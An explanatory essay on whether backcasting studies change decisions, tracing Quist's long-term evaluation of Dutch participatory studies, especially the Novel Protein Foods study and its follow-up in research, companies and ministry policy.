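# Whether backcasting studies change decisions: the long-term evidence and what it implies for AI pathway exercises

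## What backcasting is and what its organisers expect it to change

Backcasting is a way of planning in which people describe a future they want and then work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. Researchers developed it in the 1970s for energy policy, and others have since applied it to transport, water, farming, housing and company strategy. It usually covers decades. Robinson, in *Futures under glass* (1990), proposed it for changes 20 to 100 years away. A backcasting study is a completed project of this kind, and its vision is the description of the desired future that it produces.

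In *Consolidating backcasting*, Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) use an older classification that sorts studies of the future by the question behind them. Forecasters ask what will happen. Writers of exploratory scenarios ask what can happen, and typically sketch several very different futures so that an organisation can prepare for each. Backcasters start with a target and ask how to reach it.

A family with two children and an ageing car could plan ahead in three ways. With forecasting, they would look at the mileage and repair bills and predict that they will buy another car in about three years. With exploratory scenarios, they would imagine fuel prices doubling, or a new job two towns away, and check whether they could cope. With backcasting, they would decide that they want to be living without a car in ten years and work backwards from there. By then, work, school and shops must be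 within cycling distance or near a station, so they must have moved house by about year eight. The ten-year goal also affects a decision due in a few weeks, because saving a house deposit by year seven probably means not taking out a car loan this spring.

Backcasting is worth doing only when small changes would not meet the target. In the version that Mattias Höjer and colleagues developed in Sweden, organisers first check whether the target looks reachable without structural change, and if it does, they use ordinary planning instead. Karl Dreborg, another Swedish researcher, gave a fuller list of conditions in 1996, which Quist (2007) repeats in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, a doctoral thesis on what backcasting studies had led to after about ten years. The method suits a complex and persistent problem that calls for major change, when current trends are part of the problem, markets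 do not deal with the side effects, and the time horizon is long enough for real alternatives to develop. Forecasts, by contrast, are most reliable over short periods in stable systems such as existing markets.

### From policy analysis to participation

*Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976) set out two paths that American energy supply could take over the following 50 years. One extended the recent past and had the country running 450 to 800 nuclear reactors by 2000. The other started from long-term goals and centred on efficient use and renewable sources. It needed about 95 quadrillion British thermal units of primary energy in 2000, compared with 130 to 170 in most official projections. Lovins called the method "backwards-looking analysis", and John Robinson proposed the term "energy backcasting" in 1982.

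Robinson's backcasting method was a form of policy analysis. Quist describes six steps, from setting objectives to assessing the impacts of the scenario. Robinson accepted that the analysis had to connect with the policy process, but none of the steps deals with getting anyone to act. He wanted to show how feasible different energy futures were and what each would entail, not to provide a blueprint, and he left the rest to policymakers.

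In the early 1990s, researchers in the Netherlands, Sweden and Canada began to use participatory backcasting, in which companies, officials, researchers and public groups help to build the vision, partly so that they will support the next steps. Kishita and colleagues list commitment, endorsement, shared ownership, follow-up and greater legitimacy among the organisers' motives. Many Swedish studies remained expert analysis. Participation raised the standard for success. Energy analysts in the 1970s succeeded if they gave a minister better options to read, whereas organisers of participatory studies hope that participants will return to their own organisations and spend money differently.

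### The Sustainable Technology Development programme

The Dutch version of backcasting began in the environment ministry. Staff there were influenced by the Brundtland report of 1987, the United Nations report that made "sustainable development" a common phrase. They concluded that existing policies could improve environmental efficiency by a factor of two to five within 5 to 15 years, but thought the long run required far more. The Sustainable Technology Development programme started in January 1993 with the support of five ministries: environment, agriculture, economic affairs, education and science, and transport.

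The sources disagree about when the programme ended. Vergragt, in *Back-Casting for Environmental Sustainability*, dates it to 1993–1997, while Quist says it ran until 2001. *Innovationen für Nachhaltigkeit* ("Innovations for sustainability"), a 1997 German account by Schramm and Wehling, gives a budget of about 25 million guilders (roughly 11 million euros) over five years, some of it from companies. A small office in Delft, outside the ministries, ran the programme and commissioned most of the research.

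Its goal was a twentyfold environmental improvement by about 2040, known as "factor 20". The number comes from a simple identity:

I = P × A × T

Here I is total environmental impact, P is population, A is affluence per person, and T is the impact of producing one unit of affluence. Suppose that over 50 years the population doubles and affluence per person grows fivefold. P × A is then ten times as large, so T must fall to a tenth of its present value to keep I constant, and to a twentieth to halve I.

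The ministry used rough ranges as inputs, so its estimate of the required improvement ran from 10 to 30 times. Leo Jansen, the programme's first director, told Quist that the factor was partly a metaphor for the size of the task. It was still useful, because no extension of the environmental policy of 1993 would achieve an improvement that large, so participants could not respond by proposing a bit more of what they were already doing.

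The office ran fifteen or sixteen projects (sources differ on the number) on subjects such as underground freight transport, city water systems, alternatives to meat and the combined use of rural land. Schramm and Wehling describe a programme of "stimulation", meant to make people in business, research and government aware of the problem and willing to act on it, and to show that some of the innovations were feasible. It did not aim to bring finished products to market. They also report complaints from Dutch scientists and environmental organisations that the programme relied too heavily on technology. Its advisory board had no members from environmental groups or trade unions.

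The office had a rule of continuing only projects that companies put money into. So if a project from this programme turns out to have had lasting effects, some of its backers were already interested enough to pay for it before there were any results.

### The five steps

The programme's staff developed a seven-step method by trial and error. Quist compared it with three others, including Robinson's, and condensed all four into one five-step method.

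1. Strategic problem orientation. The organisers mark out the system they will study, identify who has a stake in it, and seek agreement on the normative assumptions. In the Dutch programme these were the factor 20 and a horizon of some 40 years, which key people in the ministries and in leading companies had approved before the individual studies began.
2. Developing the vision. Participants describe one or more futures that meet the goal.
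3. Backcasting analysis. They look back from the vision and work out what would have to change, how, and who would have to do it.
4. Elaboration. Researchers examine the vision in more detail, for instance its environmental gain, its economics and its appeal to consumers. The group then draws up an agenda of research, policy and business activities.
5. Embedding and follow-up. The organisers spread the results and try to get organisations to take on parts of the agenda, with agreements on who does what and who pays.

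In practice, people move back and forth between the steps. The third step, which gives the method its name, is described in surprisingly little detail. Two of the four methods in Quist's comparison list it separately, and neither specifies a technique for it. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006) write in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* that people actually reason backwards in some studies, while in others they simply plan forward with the goal in mind.

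The fifth step matters most for whether backcasting changes decisions. A competent team with a budget can complete the first four, producing a vision, an analysis and a list of recommendations. The fifth depends on people outside the team, who have their own budgets, bosses and rules. Vergragt and a co-author wrote in 1998 that "future visions alone are not enough", arguing that backcasting implies an operational plan for the present.

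In practice, studies have treated embedding less consistently. Wilson and colleagues call it a "supplementary" step, relevant to studies that seek to drive change as well as understand it. By Quist's account, the organisers of a European project on sustainable households found it so difficult that they left it out of their method, although their flow chart ends in a box for realisation and implementation. Quist kept it as a separate step because he considered it crucial. Whether the absence of a funded programme five years on counts as a failure therefore depends on the study's aims. It does if the organisers promised implementation, but not if they only wanted to explore options.

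### From study to decision

Backcasting workshops are meant to change what organisations such as ministries and food companies do years afterwards. Quist divides the time into three periods: the study itself, which takes one to three years; the five to ten years after it; and the transformation of the whole system, some 40 to 50 years out. He does not expect any vision to come true as written, and the last period is too far off to check, so the effects to look for are in the middle period. Some are follow-up, activities that carry out the agenda the study proposed. Others are spin-off, activities that grew out of the study but were not on its agenda.

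The first link in the chain is the vision. Quist takes the idea from German research on *Leitbilder*, or guiding images, in which Dierkes and colleagues studied the early histories of the diesel engine, the typewriter and the telephone. They argued that a shared picture of a future technology gives people in separate fields a common goal and a reason to join in. It also lets them try out rules that do not exist yet, and keeps their work roughly aligned without central direction. Quist assumes that a vision from a backcasting study can do the same. This is a fairly large assumption, because the technologies in the German research succeeded, and their visions took shape among the many people developing them, while a workshop vision begins with the people who accepted the invitation.

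Organisers also expect participants to go through higher-order learning, which is a change in how people define the problem or in what they would accept as a solution. The family in the example would learn in this way if they stopped asking which car to buy and started asking where to live, whereas finding out what an electric car costs is ordinary learning. Higher-order learning matters because it widens the range of things people might do. Quist puts special weight on cases where several participants shift in compatible directions, since they can then act together.

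The next changes are in networks and funding. A participant who sees an opportunity looks for partners, writes a proposal and finds someone to fund it. To trace this, Quist records who carries out each activity and what resources they bring to it. Funding is a better sign of commitment than attendance, because attending a workshop takes few of an organisation's resources.

The last link is institutionalisation, when an idea enters rules, plans, budgets or routine practice. At this stage the newcomers should expect opposition from those who benefit from the existing arrangements. A vision champion, someone who keeps promoting the vision and finding partners and money for it, may help an idea get this far. So may institutional protection, which is backing from senior people in ministries, companies or institutes that shields a study from early opposition.

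Schramm and Wehling's account of the programme's work on speciality chemicals illustrates most of this chain. Manufacturers of drugs and dyes were producing an average of 16 kilograms of waste per kilogram of product. The Delft office circulated a collection of essays in which prominent Dutch chemists described their visions of a sustainable chemical industry, and it held workshops and many individual conversations. The multinationals Akzo and Solvay contributed expertise and money. In June 1997, a research unit opened at Eindhoven University of Technology, with the companies' support, to prepare further studies.

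The vision, then a network, then funding and a small new institution all came within about four years. But for practical reasons the partners had narrowed the work to a single type of reaction, oxidation. The companies were interested because less waste promised very large cost savings, and they might well have paid for such research without a vision of 2040. Vergragt saw the narrowing as a general problem in the programme: once a project with many partners was under way, short-term objectives easily took priority, and after a while the long-term vision no longer guided the work.

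Quist's diagram of the process has a broad arrow running from the study to its later effects, but he says his framework does not model what happens in between. The framework also allows for outside influences, such as market shifts, crises and technical breakthroughs, which can help or hinder a project whatever its organisers do.

In 2006 Wilson and colleagues judged that backcasting was "often weakly linked to policy-making in the present", but there was little evidence on whether the chain holds in practice. Quist found evaluations of what participants had learned, made shortly after a study ended, and one evaluation of the Dutch programme's projects after three years, but none after five years or more. He set out to do one himself. He was not fully independent of the programme, since he had joined it in 1994 to work on its meat alternatives project, and Vergragt was one of his two supervisors.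 He had to establish what companies, ministries and researchers had done in the years since the workshops, and whether they would have done it anyway.

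## How to trace a study's effects years later

Quist looked for the effects of studies that had ended some years earlier by asking the people involved what had happened since and listing later activities on the same subject, with the organisations and money behind each. This method is good for finding possible effects, but weaker for deciding which of them happened because of the study.

### Picking the studies

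Quist found around 25 participatory backcasting studies in the Netherlands. All had used backcasting explicitly, run to their planned end and left several accessible sources of information. Each had involved people from at least three of four domains: research, business, government and the public, which he defined to include interest groups and the general media. From these he wanted studies that had ended at least five years before he examined them and that differed in how much effect they had had.

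Quist roughly scored 22 of the studies, from a minus to three pluses, and put a question mark against 12. Only two had three pluses, both from the Sustainable Technology Development programme. One ran from 1993 to 1996 and dealt with alternatives to meat. The other ran from 1994 to 1997, looked at combining farming with nature, recreation and water management, and tested the idea around Winterswijk in the east of the Netherlands. Quist chose both and added a study with a minus, on household food, which ran from 1998 to 2000 as part of the European project on sustainable households. All three concern food and farming, so what he learned about the companies and ministries in one case could help him with the next.

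Comparing two successes with a failure is a sensible way to study how effects come about, but it can't show how often backcasting works. To find that out, Quist would have had to trace all 25 studies or a random sample of them, and to include studies that stopped early, which are probably among the clearest failures.

### Interviews, documents and the inventory

Quist did his fieldwork in 2004 and 2005. He lists 30 interviews: 12 for the meat study, 8 for the household study and 10 for the land-use study. Most were face to face, a few were by telephone and one was in writing. He spoke to the managers of the original projects, researchers, company staff, provincial officials and people at organisations that had funded later work. He also put shorter questions to more than 20 others, and collected reports, internal papers and web pages on the studies and what came after them.

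His checklist began with the interviewee's part in the study and why the study had attracted their organisation. He then asked what had gone well or badly and what they had learned. The central questions covered, domain by domain, later activities that the study had started or considerably influenced. For each activity, he asked about its history, the people who mattered, the resources they had found and what the interviewee thought the vision had contributed. He finished with outside events and future prospects.

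To organise the answers, Quist adapted a theory of industrial networks by Håkansson, who had studied companies and their suppliers. Quist's version starts from an activity instead of a company. It counts a research programme, a product development project or a ministry's policy programme as one activity, however many parts it has. Readers can therefore learn very little from the number of activities on the list, and rather more from the names and sums beside them.

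For the years after a study he used 13 indicators, in five groups:

| Group | What Quist looked for |
|---|---|
| Networks | Activities; the actors carrying them out; the money and other resources they had mobilised |
| Guidance ("where to go") | A shared picture of the desired future; people from different fields and domains working in line with it; alternative rules |
| Orientation ("what to do") | New research and thinking in line with the vision; actors and resources drawn towards it; daily coordination without a central manager |
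| Competing visions | New rival visions; the influence of the dominant one |
| Institutions | Changes in existing rules and institutions; resistance from those institutions and their backers |

Quist used a longer set of 23 indicators for the study itself, including who took part, what they learned and how the organisers ran it. For outside influences he had only a six-item checklist, ranging from crises to international developments. The indicators are qualitative, and he assessed them from the interviews and documents, mostly by judging whether something was present.

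The vision indicators are the hardest to use, because a company whose plans match the vision may have been guided by it or may have had the same idea independently. A match is a reason to look further, but it becomes evidence of influence only when someone can show how the vision reached the people who made the plans.

Quist searched the interviews and documents for changed rules and habits as signs of institutionalisation. Resistance from established organisations is also informative, since they have little reason to fight an idea that nobody is carrying out. In the household case, Quist found neither institutionalisation nor resistance.

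### Levels of effect

Quist does not rank the effects he finds. The scale below builds on his categories and makes it easier to compare studies that had very different effects.

1. **Report only.** The study produced a vision and perhaps an agenda, and nobody did anything further with them.
2. **Changed views.** Participants define the problem differently, or accept solutions they would have ruled out before.
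3. **Networks and proposals.** People from several organisations prepare a joint plan or a grant application, mostly in their own working time.
4. **Funded programmes.** Somebody with a budget pays for research, a pilot or product development.
5. **Changed decisions.** A company, ministry or local authority changes a product, a rule, a plan or a regular budget.
6. **System change.** The alternative has replaced a large part of the old way of producing or consuming.

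Quist counts the knowledge from a research programme as institutionalisation once it has become part of the national system for food research. But on this scale it stays at the fourth level until an organisation does something differently outside the programme. Otherwise any large enough grant would count as a changed decision, even though research programmes often end without one.

A study can also skip levels. For example, a report goes straight to the fifth level if a minister reads it and changes a rule the next month. A higher level does not always mean a more valuable effect, since a small change in a product may matter less than a research programme that trains 15 people. Backcasting studies mostly cannot reach the sixth level within ten years.

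The level records only how far an activity got, so for every activity on the list an evaluator also has to judge whether the study contributed to it.

### Whether the study made the difference

Attribution means deciding whether a later event happened because of the plan. It depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the plan. The family who planned to be living without a car in ten years had no car eight years later and lived beside a station. The plan may have led to this, or they may have moved because one parent found a job in the city, and the car may have failed its inspection the same winter. The plan may also explain only part of the outcome. Perhaps they would have moved without it, but three years later and to a house with a garage.

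Quist had to make this kind of judgement about two European projects. The first, HiCS ("Highly Customised Solutions"), worked on services such as food delivery for people who were ill or disabled. Several people and organisations from the household project took part and used similar ideas and methods. The second, Suspronet, was a network on combining products with services, and some of its food researchers had also been in the household project. Silvester and Vergragt, two of his interviewees from Delft's side of the household project, said both were linked to it.

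Quist decided that neither HiCS nor Suspronet was a spin-off. For HiCS he relied on an interview with Luiten, of the research institute TNO, who did not consider it a result of the household project. For Suspronet he relied on Tukker, also of TNO, who denied any influence because the network was concerned with short-term innovation in companies. Quist explains that the same people carried the same ideas into both HiCS and the household project, which "suggests spin-off that is not there".

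This is plausible, and it shows why shared people are such poor evidence. The point can be put as a formula:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the study mattered) / P(evidence if it did not)

The numbers here are invented. Suppose 90% of the projects that a study influenced share people with it. In a small country with few specialists in sustainable food, perhaps 70% of the projects it did not influence do too. The ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so finding the same people in the study and a project is weak evidence of influence. Now suppose 40% of influenced grant applications would repeat an unusual target from the study's vision, but only 2% of the others would. The ratio is then 20, so one application that repeats the target is much stronger evidence than a long list of shared names.

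Still, Quist's explanation does not quite settle the matter. An idea that participants took to HiCS would be the kind of spin-off he was looking for only if they had picked it up in the household workshops, rather than already holding it beforehand. Finding out would require their earlier papers or proposals, and one interviewee's opinion is a weak substitute.

The third near miss is a correction to an earlier evaluation, which had treated research on a related topic as an effect of the meat study. Coenen, who examined the Dutch programme's projects three years after they ended, had suggested that new protein foods were a research theme at the Wageningen Centre for Food Sciences. That would have been an impressive result, since the centre was one of the country's top technological institutes. Vereijken, a researcher at another institute in Wageningen, told Quist that the centre worked on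 bulk foods, not niche products. Its work on protein structure was relevant to meat alternatives, but the study had not caused it. Quist took it off the list, although the centre did help to pay for a later research programme on the subject.

Quist was less strict elsewhere. In 2005 the dairy company Campina launched Valess, a meat substitute made from milk protein. Campina had attended an early meeting of the meat study, but Quist could not confirm any connection between the meeting and the product, which began with a patent bought from an independent cook. He still lists Valess among the follow-up and spin-off, though on the evidence he gives, HiCS has a better claim to be listed. He also lists a pig stable built by the company Nutreco as spin-off of the land-use work, but leaves its cost out of his totals because the programme had hardly influenced the stable. His inventory is therefore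 best read as a list of candidates, and the larger ones are worth checking individually.

### Which way the weaknesses push

The lack of a comparison group probably matters most, and it makes the studies look more effective than they were. Quist searched for activities on the same subjects as the studies, and some of these would have existed anyway. Dutch consumption of meat alternatives was already growing by 10–15% a year, and he judged that the small producers on his list were mostly carrying on with their own business. His funding totals have a similar problem, because they are gross amounts and an evaluator would want the net. The agriculture ministry's contribution to research on the land-use study came out of existing research programmes, so at least part of it would have gone to other agricultural research.

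The search could also miss effects because it worked outwards from people who knew the studies. A company that read a report, used an idea and never contacted anyone would be hard to find. This is a particular worry for the household study, where none of the eight listed interviewees worked for a food company or an appliance maker. Quist's account of discussions inside two such companies comes from a researcher in Delft. The study may therefore have influenced firms more than he found, although two of the keenest companies had since been taken over and had dropped the subject.

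Interviewees had their own reasons to claim or deny influence. Project managers want their projects to have mattered, and the former manager of the land-use study had also since founded a consultancy that applied the method in other regions. A company, however, has little to gain from crediting a government workshop with its product, and people who lead a new research project need it to look new. Honest people also forget where they first heard an idea. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, so the result depends on whom the evaluator asks. If many interviewees are former organisers, the evaluator will probably give the study too much credit, though for HiCS and Suspronet, Quist accepted the word of those who denied a link.

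Quist also had ties to the studies he traced. He had worked on the meat study and run the Dutch household study. He had not worked on the land-use study, but he had written an earlier case study of it with Vergragt, one of his two supervisors, whom he also interviewed. Both supervisors co-authored the journal article on this work, *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011).

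The evaluator judges the study he ran himself most harshly, saying it cannot count as a great success, so crude self-promotion is unlikely to explain his findings. It is harder to rule out that, after a decade working on the method, he may blame failures on how people organised a study more readily than on the method itself. But an insider knows whom to call, and an outsider might well have found fewer traces of all three studies.

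Finally, the length of the follow-up matters. Quist's thesis has "the impact after 10 years" in its subtitle, and in the abstract he gives seven to ten years after completion. But the household study ended in mid-2000 and he did the interviews for it between March and July 2005, about five years later. The other two studies had about eight years, with a few later updates. The shorter period gave the household study's proposals less time to find funding, which could exaggerate the contrast between its failure and the others' success. The effect was probably small, because each of the other studies already had a funded research programme within three years of ending. A longer follow-up gives slow effects time to appear, but it also includes more elections, takeovers and market changes that could explain the same events.

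### What process tracing and comparisons would add

Process tracing can fill the gap that Quist's framework leaves between a study and its later effects. An investigator lists each link that must have existed if the study caused a decision, and checks each one against dated evidence. If the study led to a proposal, for example, the person who wrote it must have known about the study first. If the first draft is older than the first workshop, the claim fails or must be limited to an influence on later drafts. The investigator also looks for evidence that would be hard to explain without the study, such as minutes in which a board cites its results as the reason for a grant. The investigator tests rival explanations in the same way, for example that the board had already chosen the subject.

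Quist came close to this in his account of the largest research programme that followed the meat study. In 1995 the Dutch research council NWO wanted to fund a multidisciplinary programme on an environmental issue. It discussed possible subjects with a small group of scientists, including the chair of the Sustainable Technology Development programme. The group proposed building on that programme's results, including the work on meat alternatives. This link is specific and believable, but Quist's source for it is the chair himself. Minutes of the discussion, or the memory of someone else in the group, would make it much stronger and might also show which subject was the runner-up. NWO intended to fund research on some environmental subject anyway, so the study probably affected the choice of subject more than the amount of environmental research.

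Process tracing examines one decision at a time, so it cannot easily show how much would have happened across a whole field without the studies. A more useful method for that is to compare the studied subjects with those that the programme's office in Delft dropped because no company would contribute. If the dropped subjects attracted nearly as much research and investment over the next eight years, the studies added little. If they attracted far less, the comparison would overstate the effect of backcasting, because part of the difference would come from the companies' greater interest in the subjects that were kept.

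Another way to trace a study's effects is to compare countries, which Quist does in part. He found no substantial multidisciplinary academic research on new protein foods abroad, which suggests that the meat study affected research at Dutch universities. The evidence is thin because it comes partly from the study's own former manager. Companies abroad already had successful brands such as Quorn, so the case for an effect on products is weaker than for an effect on research.

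Some developments resembling the household study's visions came about independently of it, according to Quist. Siemens, with no environmental purpose in mind, marketed a front door that could take in food deliveries when nobody was home. Community centres in rural areas offered more services to local people, and regional markets for organic food appeared. If the study's participants had been involved in any of these, an evaluator could easily have counted that development as a success for the study.

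## The Dutch study of meat alternatives and what followed it

The Novel Protein Foods study ran from early 1993 to late 1996 and covered foods from plants, moulds and other non-animal sources that people would be happy to eat instead of meat. It is the easiest of Quist's cases to trace to the present because Dutch researchers and supermarkets now publish yearly figures on how much plant protein people eat and buy.

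The June 1992 proposal for the Sustainable Technology Development programme already included the idea of a meat-like product that might be grown from animal tissue. The agriculture ministry agreed to lead the work, with strong support from the National Council for Agricultural Research, an advisory body of researchers and companies. One group on the council firmly opposed the work and wanted research on making livestock farming more profitable. The council accepted the subject after renaming it from "alternative protein sources" to "Novel Protein Foods", which sounded more neutral. Quist writes that Dutch food researchers had no programme on meat alternatives at the time, and that Unilever was wary because soya-based substitutes had failed on the market in the late 1960s.

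In early 1993 Leo Jansen, the programme's director, and a colleague from the council sounded out scientists and the research managers of Unilever and Gist-brocades, a fermentation company. The consultancy Arthur D. Little then identified 15 categories of protein and processing technology, nearly all with large potential environmental gains. The economics ministry would contribute only if companies did. Gist-brocades soon agreed, but Unilever took more persuading. Hans Linsen, a former director of Unilever's Dutch research laboratory, managed the project.

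Nine research groups started work in 1994. The technologists compared ways of extracting protein and giving it a texture, but made no food. Economists estimated costs, environmental researchers calculated impacts over the whole production chain, and consumer researchers looked at what people might eat. Pork was the benchmark. The team dropped tissue culture early because it needed too much energy and was too far from working. It then defined 18 options and narrowed them to seven, which used protein from sources such as peas, lucerne, lupins and moulds.

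The organisers also held three day-and-a-half meetings with companies such as Campina and the supermarket chain Albert Heijn, and with consumer and environmental groups. Some participants objected that the project neglected the option of eating less meat. According to Loeber, who evaluated the study as it ended, its fixed objectives left no room for that debate, and the project team made little use of the participants' comments.

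The researchers concluded that the seven options would have 10 to 30 times less environmental impact than pork, and that large-scale introduction was feasible if much more research was funded. They proposed an agenda ranging from consumer research and product development to regulation that would help the new sector grow and the meat sector shrink.

### Where the 40% came from

In the vision, novel protein foods would replace 5% of Dutch meat consumption by 2005 and 40% by 2035. The lecture slides *Backcasting for sustainable futures and system innovations* (Quist, 2007) give the second date as 2040. The thesis date of 2035 is more likely to be right, because the figure came from a 1995 trend analysis that looked 40 years ahead, whereas 2040 was the horizon of the whole programme.

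The researchers expected processed products such as sausages and mince to grow from 45% to 75% of meat consumption, while steaks and similar cuts fell from 55% to 25%. (Quist's wording is ambiguous, but each pair of figures adds up to 100.) They assumed that the new foods could take half of the first group and none of the second:

0.5 × 75% + 0 × 25% = 37.5%

This is presumably the "nearly 40%" of the vision, so the number at the centre of this backcasting study relied heavily on forecasting. It also depended on the new foods matching meat in quality and in what consumers wanted from it. Participants, who assumed no exceptional government support, did not widely accept the 40% figure, but they thought 5% would be easy.

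Van Boekel, a food technologist at Wageningen University, told Quist that most of his Dutch colleagues had blamed the environmental impact of food on farming alone, and that the study made them look at processing as well. This change in how they saw the problem counts as higher-order learning, the second level of effect, but the evidence for it is one interview about ten years after the study.

### Profetas

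The largest research follow-up was Profetas (Protein Foods, Environment, Technology And Society), which began in late 1999 and held its final symposium in October 2004. Nearly 50 people at three universities and several research institutes worked on its 15 doctoral and postdoctoral projects. They investigated whether a partial shift from animal to plant protein in rich countries would be technically feasible, socially desirable and more sustainable. Linsen chaired the programme committee.

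| Funder | Guilders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Central board of the research council NWO | 1.1 million | 38% |
| NWO's social science division and the technology foundation STW | about 1.1 million | 38% |
| Ministry of Agriculture | 0.4 million | 14% |
| Wageningen Centre for Food Sciences and five companies | 0.3 million | 10% |

The total is about 2.9 million guilders (1.3 million euros), slightly less than the consultants had proposed spending on the study itself.

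The researchers dropped the vision's 40% target, left out moulds and other microbes, and concentrated on a single crop, the green pea. They also widened the question from the Dutch diet to the world's protein supply. These changes suited the universities better than the companies. DSM's staff found the results too fundamental for product development, and Unilever saw little point in peas without a large international supplier. Three of the five companies left before the end, because of a takeover, a sale and a change of strategy unrelated to Profetas.

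Quist argues that a vision may have to be adjusted before new groups will take it up, and he found that a stable core survived, the belief that sustainable protein foods without meat would become important in people's diets. This description is probably accurate, but a core belief like this makes influence harder to detect, since plenty of vegetarians held it before 1993.

The study probably added to Dutch research spending an amount equal to about 10% of Profetas's budget, and at most about a quarter. NWO was going to fund some environmental research anyway, and the small group that included the Sustainable Technology Development programme's chair only suggested the subject. If the group had chosen water or transport, the board's 1.1 million guilders would have gone there. The social science division and STW exist to fund research, so they would have spent their share on other projects,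 though perhaps not environmental ones. The ministry might have put its 400,000 into other agricultural research. The 300,000 from the companies and the food centre is most likely to have been new money.

Its effect on the subject of the research was probably much larger. NWO invited two research schools to write a proposal related to nutrition, and the Wageningen scientists who helped to write it were already working on novel protein foods, which put the subject high on the agenda. It then took them and their partners until early 1999 to get the proposal through several rounds of review and past two funding bodies with incompatible rules. Probably no one would have made that effort for meat alternatives if a group of researchers had not already formed around them.

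Still, NWO held its discussion in 1995, when the study had produced only interim results, so the final report cannot have prompted the choice. The chair could also have recommended another of the programme's projects. The group included the director of the Institute for Environmental Studies in Amsterdam, which wanted to expand into food and agriculture and later took part in Profetas. The same people might therefore have agreed on a different food subject.

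A reasonable guess is that, without the study, there was a one in five chance of a similar programme on meat alternatives by 1999. On that guess, the study moved an expected 2.3 million guilders of research (80% of 2.9 million) to a subject that Dutch scientists had been ignoring.

### What the companies did

The study's clearest effect on business is a joint research project to make a food ingredient from mould protein. Gist-brocades, TNO Nutrition and Boekos started it in 1997, just after the chemical company DSM took over Gist-brocades, and a government innovation scheme paid for most of it. Gist-brocades had helped pay for the study, and TNO Nutrition, a research institute, had done some of its technical work. Boekos, then the main Dutch producer of meat alternatives, had come across the study in early 1996. Three of the study's seven options used moulds, so the partners, subject and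 dates are all consistent with the study having led to the project.

Gist-brocades might have done something similar anyway. It already knew how to work with yeasts and moulds, and Quorn had shown that mould protein could sell. It may have sponsored the study because it was considering such a product. It is more likely that the study brought the partners together, and perhaps started the project a few years earlier, than that it gave the company the idea.

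DSM reached product development with a new partner but postponed the launch at the end of 2004. A price war between Dutch supermarkets had begun in late 2003, and meat became so cheap that a new alternative could hardly compete. Short-term profit had also become more important within the company. The project therefore reached the fourth level, a funded programme, but had no product on sale.

Most of the other companies stopped sooner. Another food group took over Boekos in 2001 and ended all its non-meat activities. Before the takeover, Boekos had applied with partners for 450,000 euros to study sustainable kitchens and food chains, and had joined TNO and Philips in a proposal for appliances to cook the new foods. Neither application succeeded. Avebe, a potato starch cooperative that had co-funded the last part of the study, spent several years trying to extract protein from lucerne and grass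 and gave up in 2002. Unilever took a general interest in Profetas but developed no meat alternatives.

A catering company (Sodexho), a wholesaler and a medium-sized producer tested meat alternatives in canteens. Quist estimates that these projects cost several million euros in total, some of it public money, which made them larger than Profetas. But he says only that the vision may have inspired them, and he does not describe how it reached the people in charge. Adding up the sums on his list would therefore give this weak link more weight than the much better documented link to Profetas.

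### Valess

By 2007 Quist was using Valess, a meat substitute from the large Dutch food company Campina, as his example of a product that came out of the study. That would be an impressive effect if the link held. DairyReporter's *New meat alternative on market has roots in low-fat milk* (2005) reported that Valess, launched that February, was made from low-fat milk and seaweed extract and contained 15 to 16% milk protein. The study was about protein from non-animal sources, and none of its options used milk.

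The dates do not support a link between the meeting and the product either. Campina attended the meeting in December 1994, but its researchers began work on the product around 2001, about four years before the launch. Van Boekel thought that the knowledge built up by Profetas was probably why Campina wanted to enter the market, although Campina was not one of the programme's five companies and sold milk, whereas Profetas studied peas.

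Ordinary business reasons are enough to explain Campina's decision. The company had milk protein to sell, the market for meat alternatives was growing, and someone offered it a better product. It spent 3 million euros on the marketing campaign, more than twice the budget of Profetas. Valess went on sale in Belgium in 2007 and Germany in 2009, according to World Food Innovations' *Valess®, a dairy-based meat substitute*. Without the study, Campina would very probably have launched the same product at about the same time. Evidence that, for example, a manager attended the 1994 meeting and later argued for buying the patent would change that judgement, but Quist found no such person.

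### What the ministries did

The study did affect policy at the environment ministry for a few years. How it did so is partly documented, because Quist and others had described the study as a case in a background report for an advisory council, which published its advice on sustainable consumption in 1996. The ministry's unit for products and consumption then took up the subject.

The unit could not use the results as they stood. Quist reports that officials found them "too academic and too elaborate" for policy on food consumption. The officials had a vision for 2035 but needed measures that would affect what people bought in the next few years. So they commissioned another study, which in 1999 recommended stimulating demand and improving the image of meat alternatives. The ministry then helped producers such as Boekos, arranged talks with environmental groups about genetically modified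 soya, and helped pay for events, including a national day of vegetarian food in 2004.

This counts as a changed decision, the fifth level, on a small scale, but it was fragile. After responsibility for food consumption moved to the agriculture ministry in 2001, meat alternatives for people got little attention.

The agriculture ministry had led the study and in 1999 had paid its share of Profetas. By 2004 it thought that it had done enough and that the rest was up to the market. Quist attributes this partly to a growing awareness that the new foods might compete with meat. In October 2006 the minister told parliament in an official response to Profetas that the government could not dictate a "protein transition", a shift from animal to plant protein.

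The ministry was still interested in new proteins, but for animal feed. After the outbreak of BSE, or mad cow disease, the authorities had banned animal protein from feed, and farmers had become more dependent on soya. Researchers on a Wageningen project on new protein foods also turned to feed. They decided that consumers were hard to persuade and looked instead at feeding the proteins to farmed fish and veal calves. Within ten years, some of the work on replacing meat had become work on producing it with less environmental damage.

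### Dutch protein policy since 2007

The subject soon returned to politics by another route. In February 2008 the Senate passed a motion by Niko Koffeman of the Party for the Animals asking the government to give special attention to projects that would replace animal protein with plant protein. The agriculture ministry, Ministerie van LNV (2008), replied in June with a list of what it was doing. The list included new research by Blonk, an environmental consultancy, and by DRIFT, an institute that studies long-term social change. Both projects had followed questions in parliament. The reply did not mention Profetas, which had ended less than four years earlier, or the study behind it. The next year the agriculture minister, Verburg (2009), sent parliament a policy agenda that also responded to the Blonk and DRIFT reports.

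In the 2008 letter, the minister wanted a dialogue that would produce a shared picture of how the protein question should eventually be resolved, which is very close to the vision in a backcasting study. But long-term visions had become common in Dutch environmental policy by then, so the similarity is weak evidence of a link to one study.

The phrase "protein transition" may be a better clue. Aiking and colleagues used it in their 2006 book on Profetas, and the minister's response that year dealt with the same idea. The phrase is now the standard name for the policy, and Profetas may have helped to spread it. Checking this would mean looking for the earliest uses in ministry papers. Even if the ministry took the term from Profetas, that would not show that the policy would have been different without the study.

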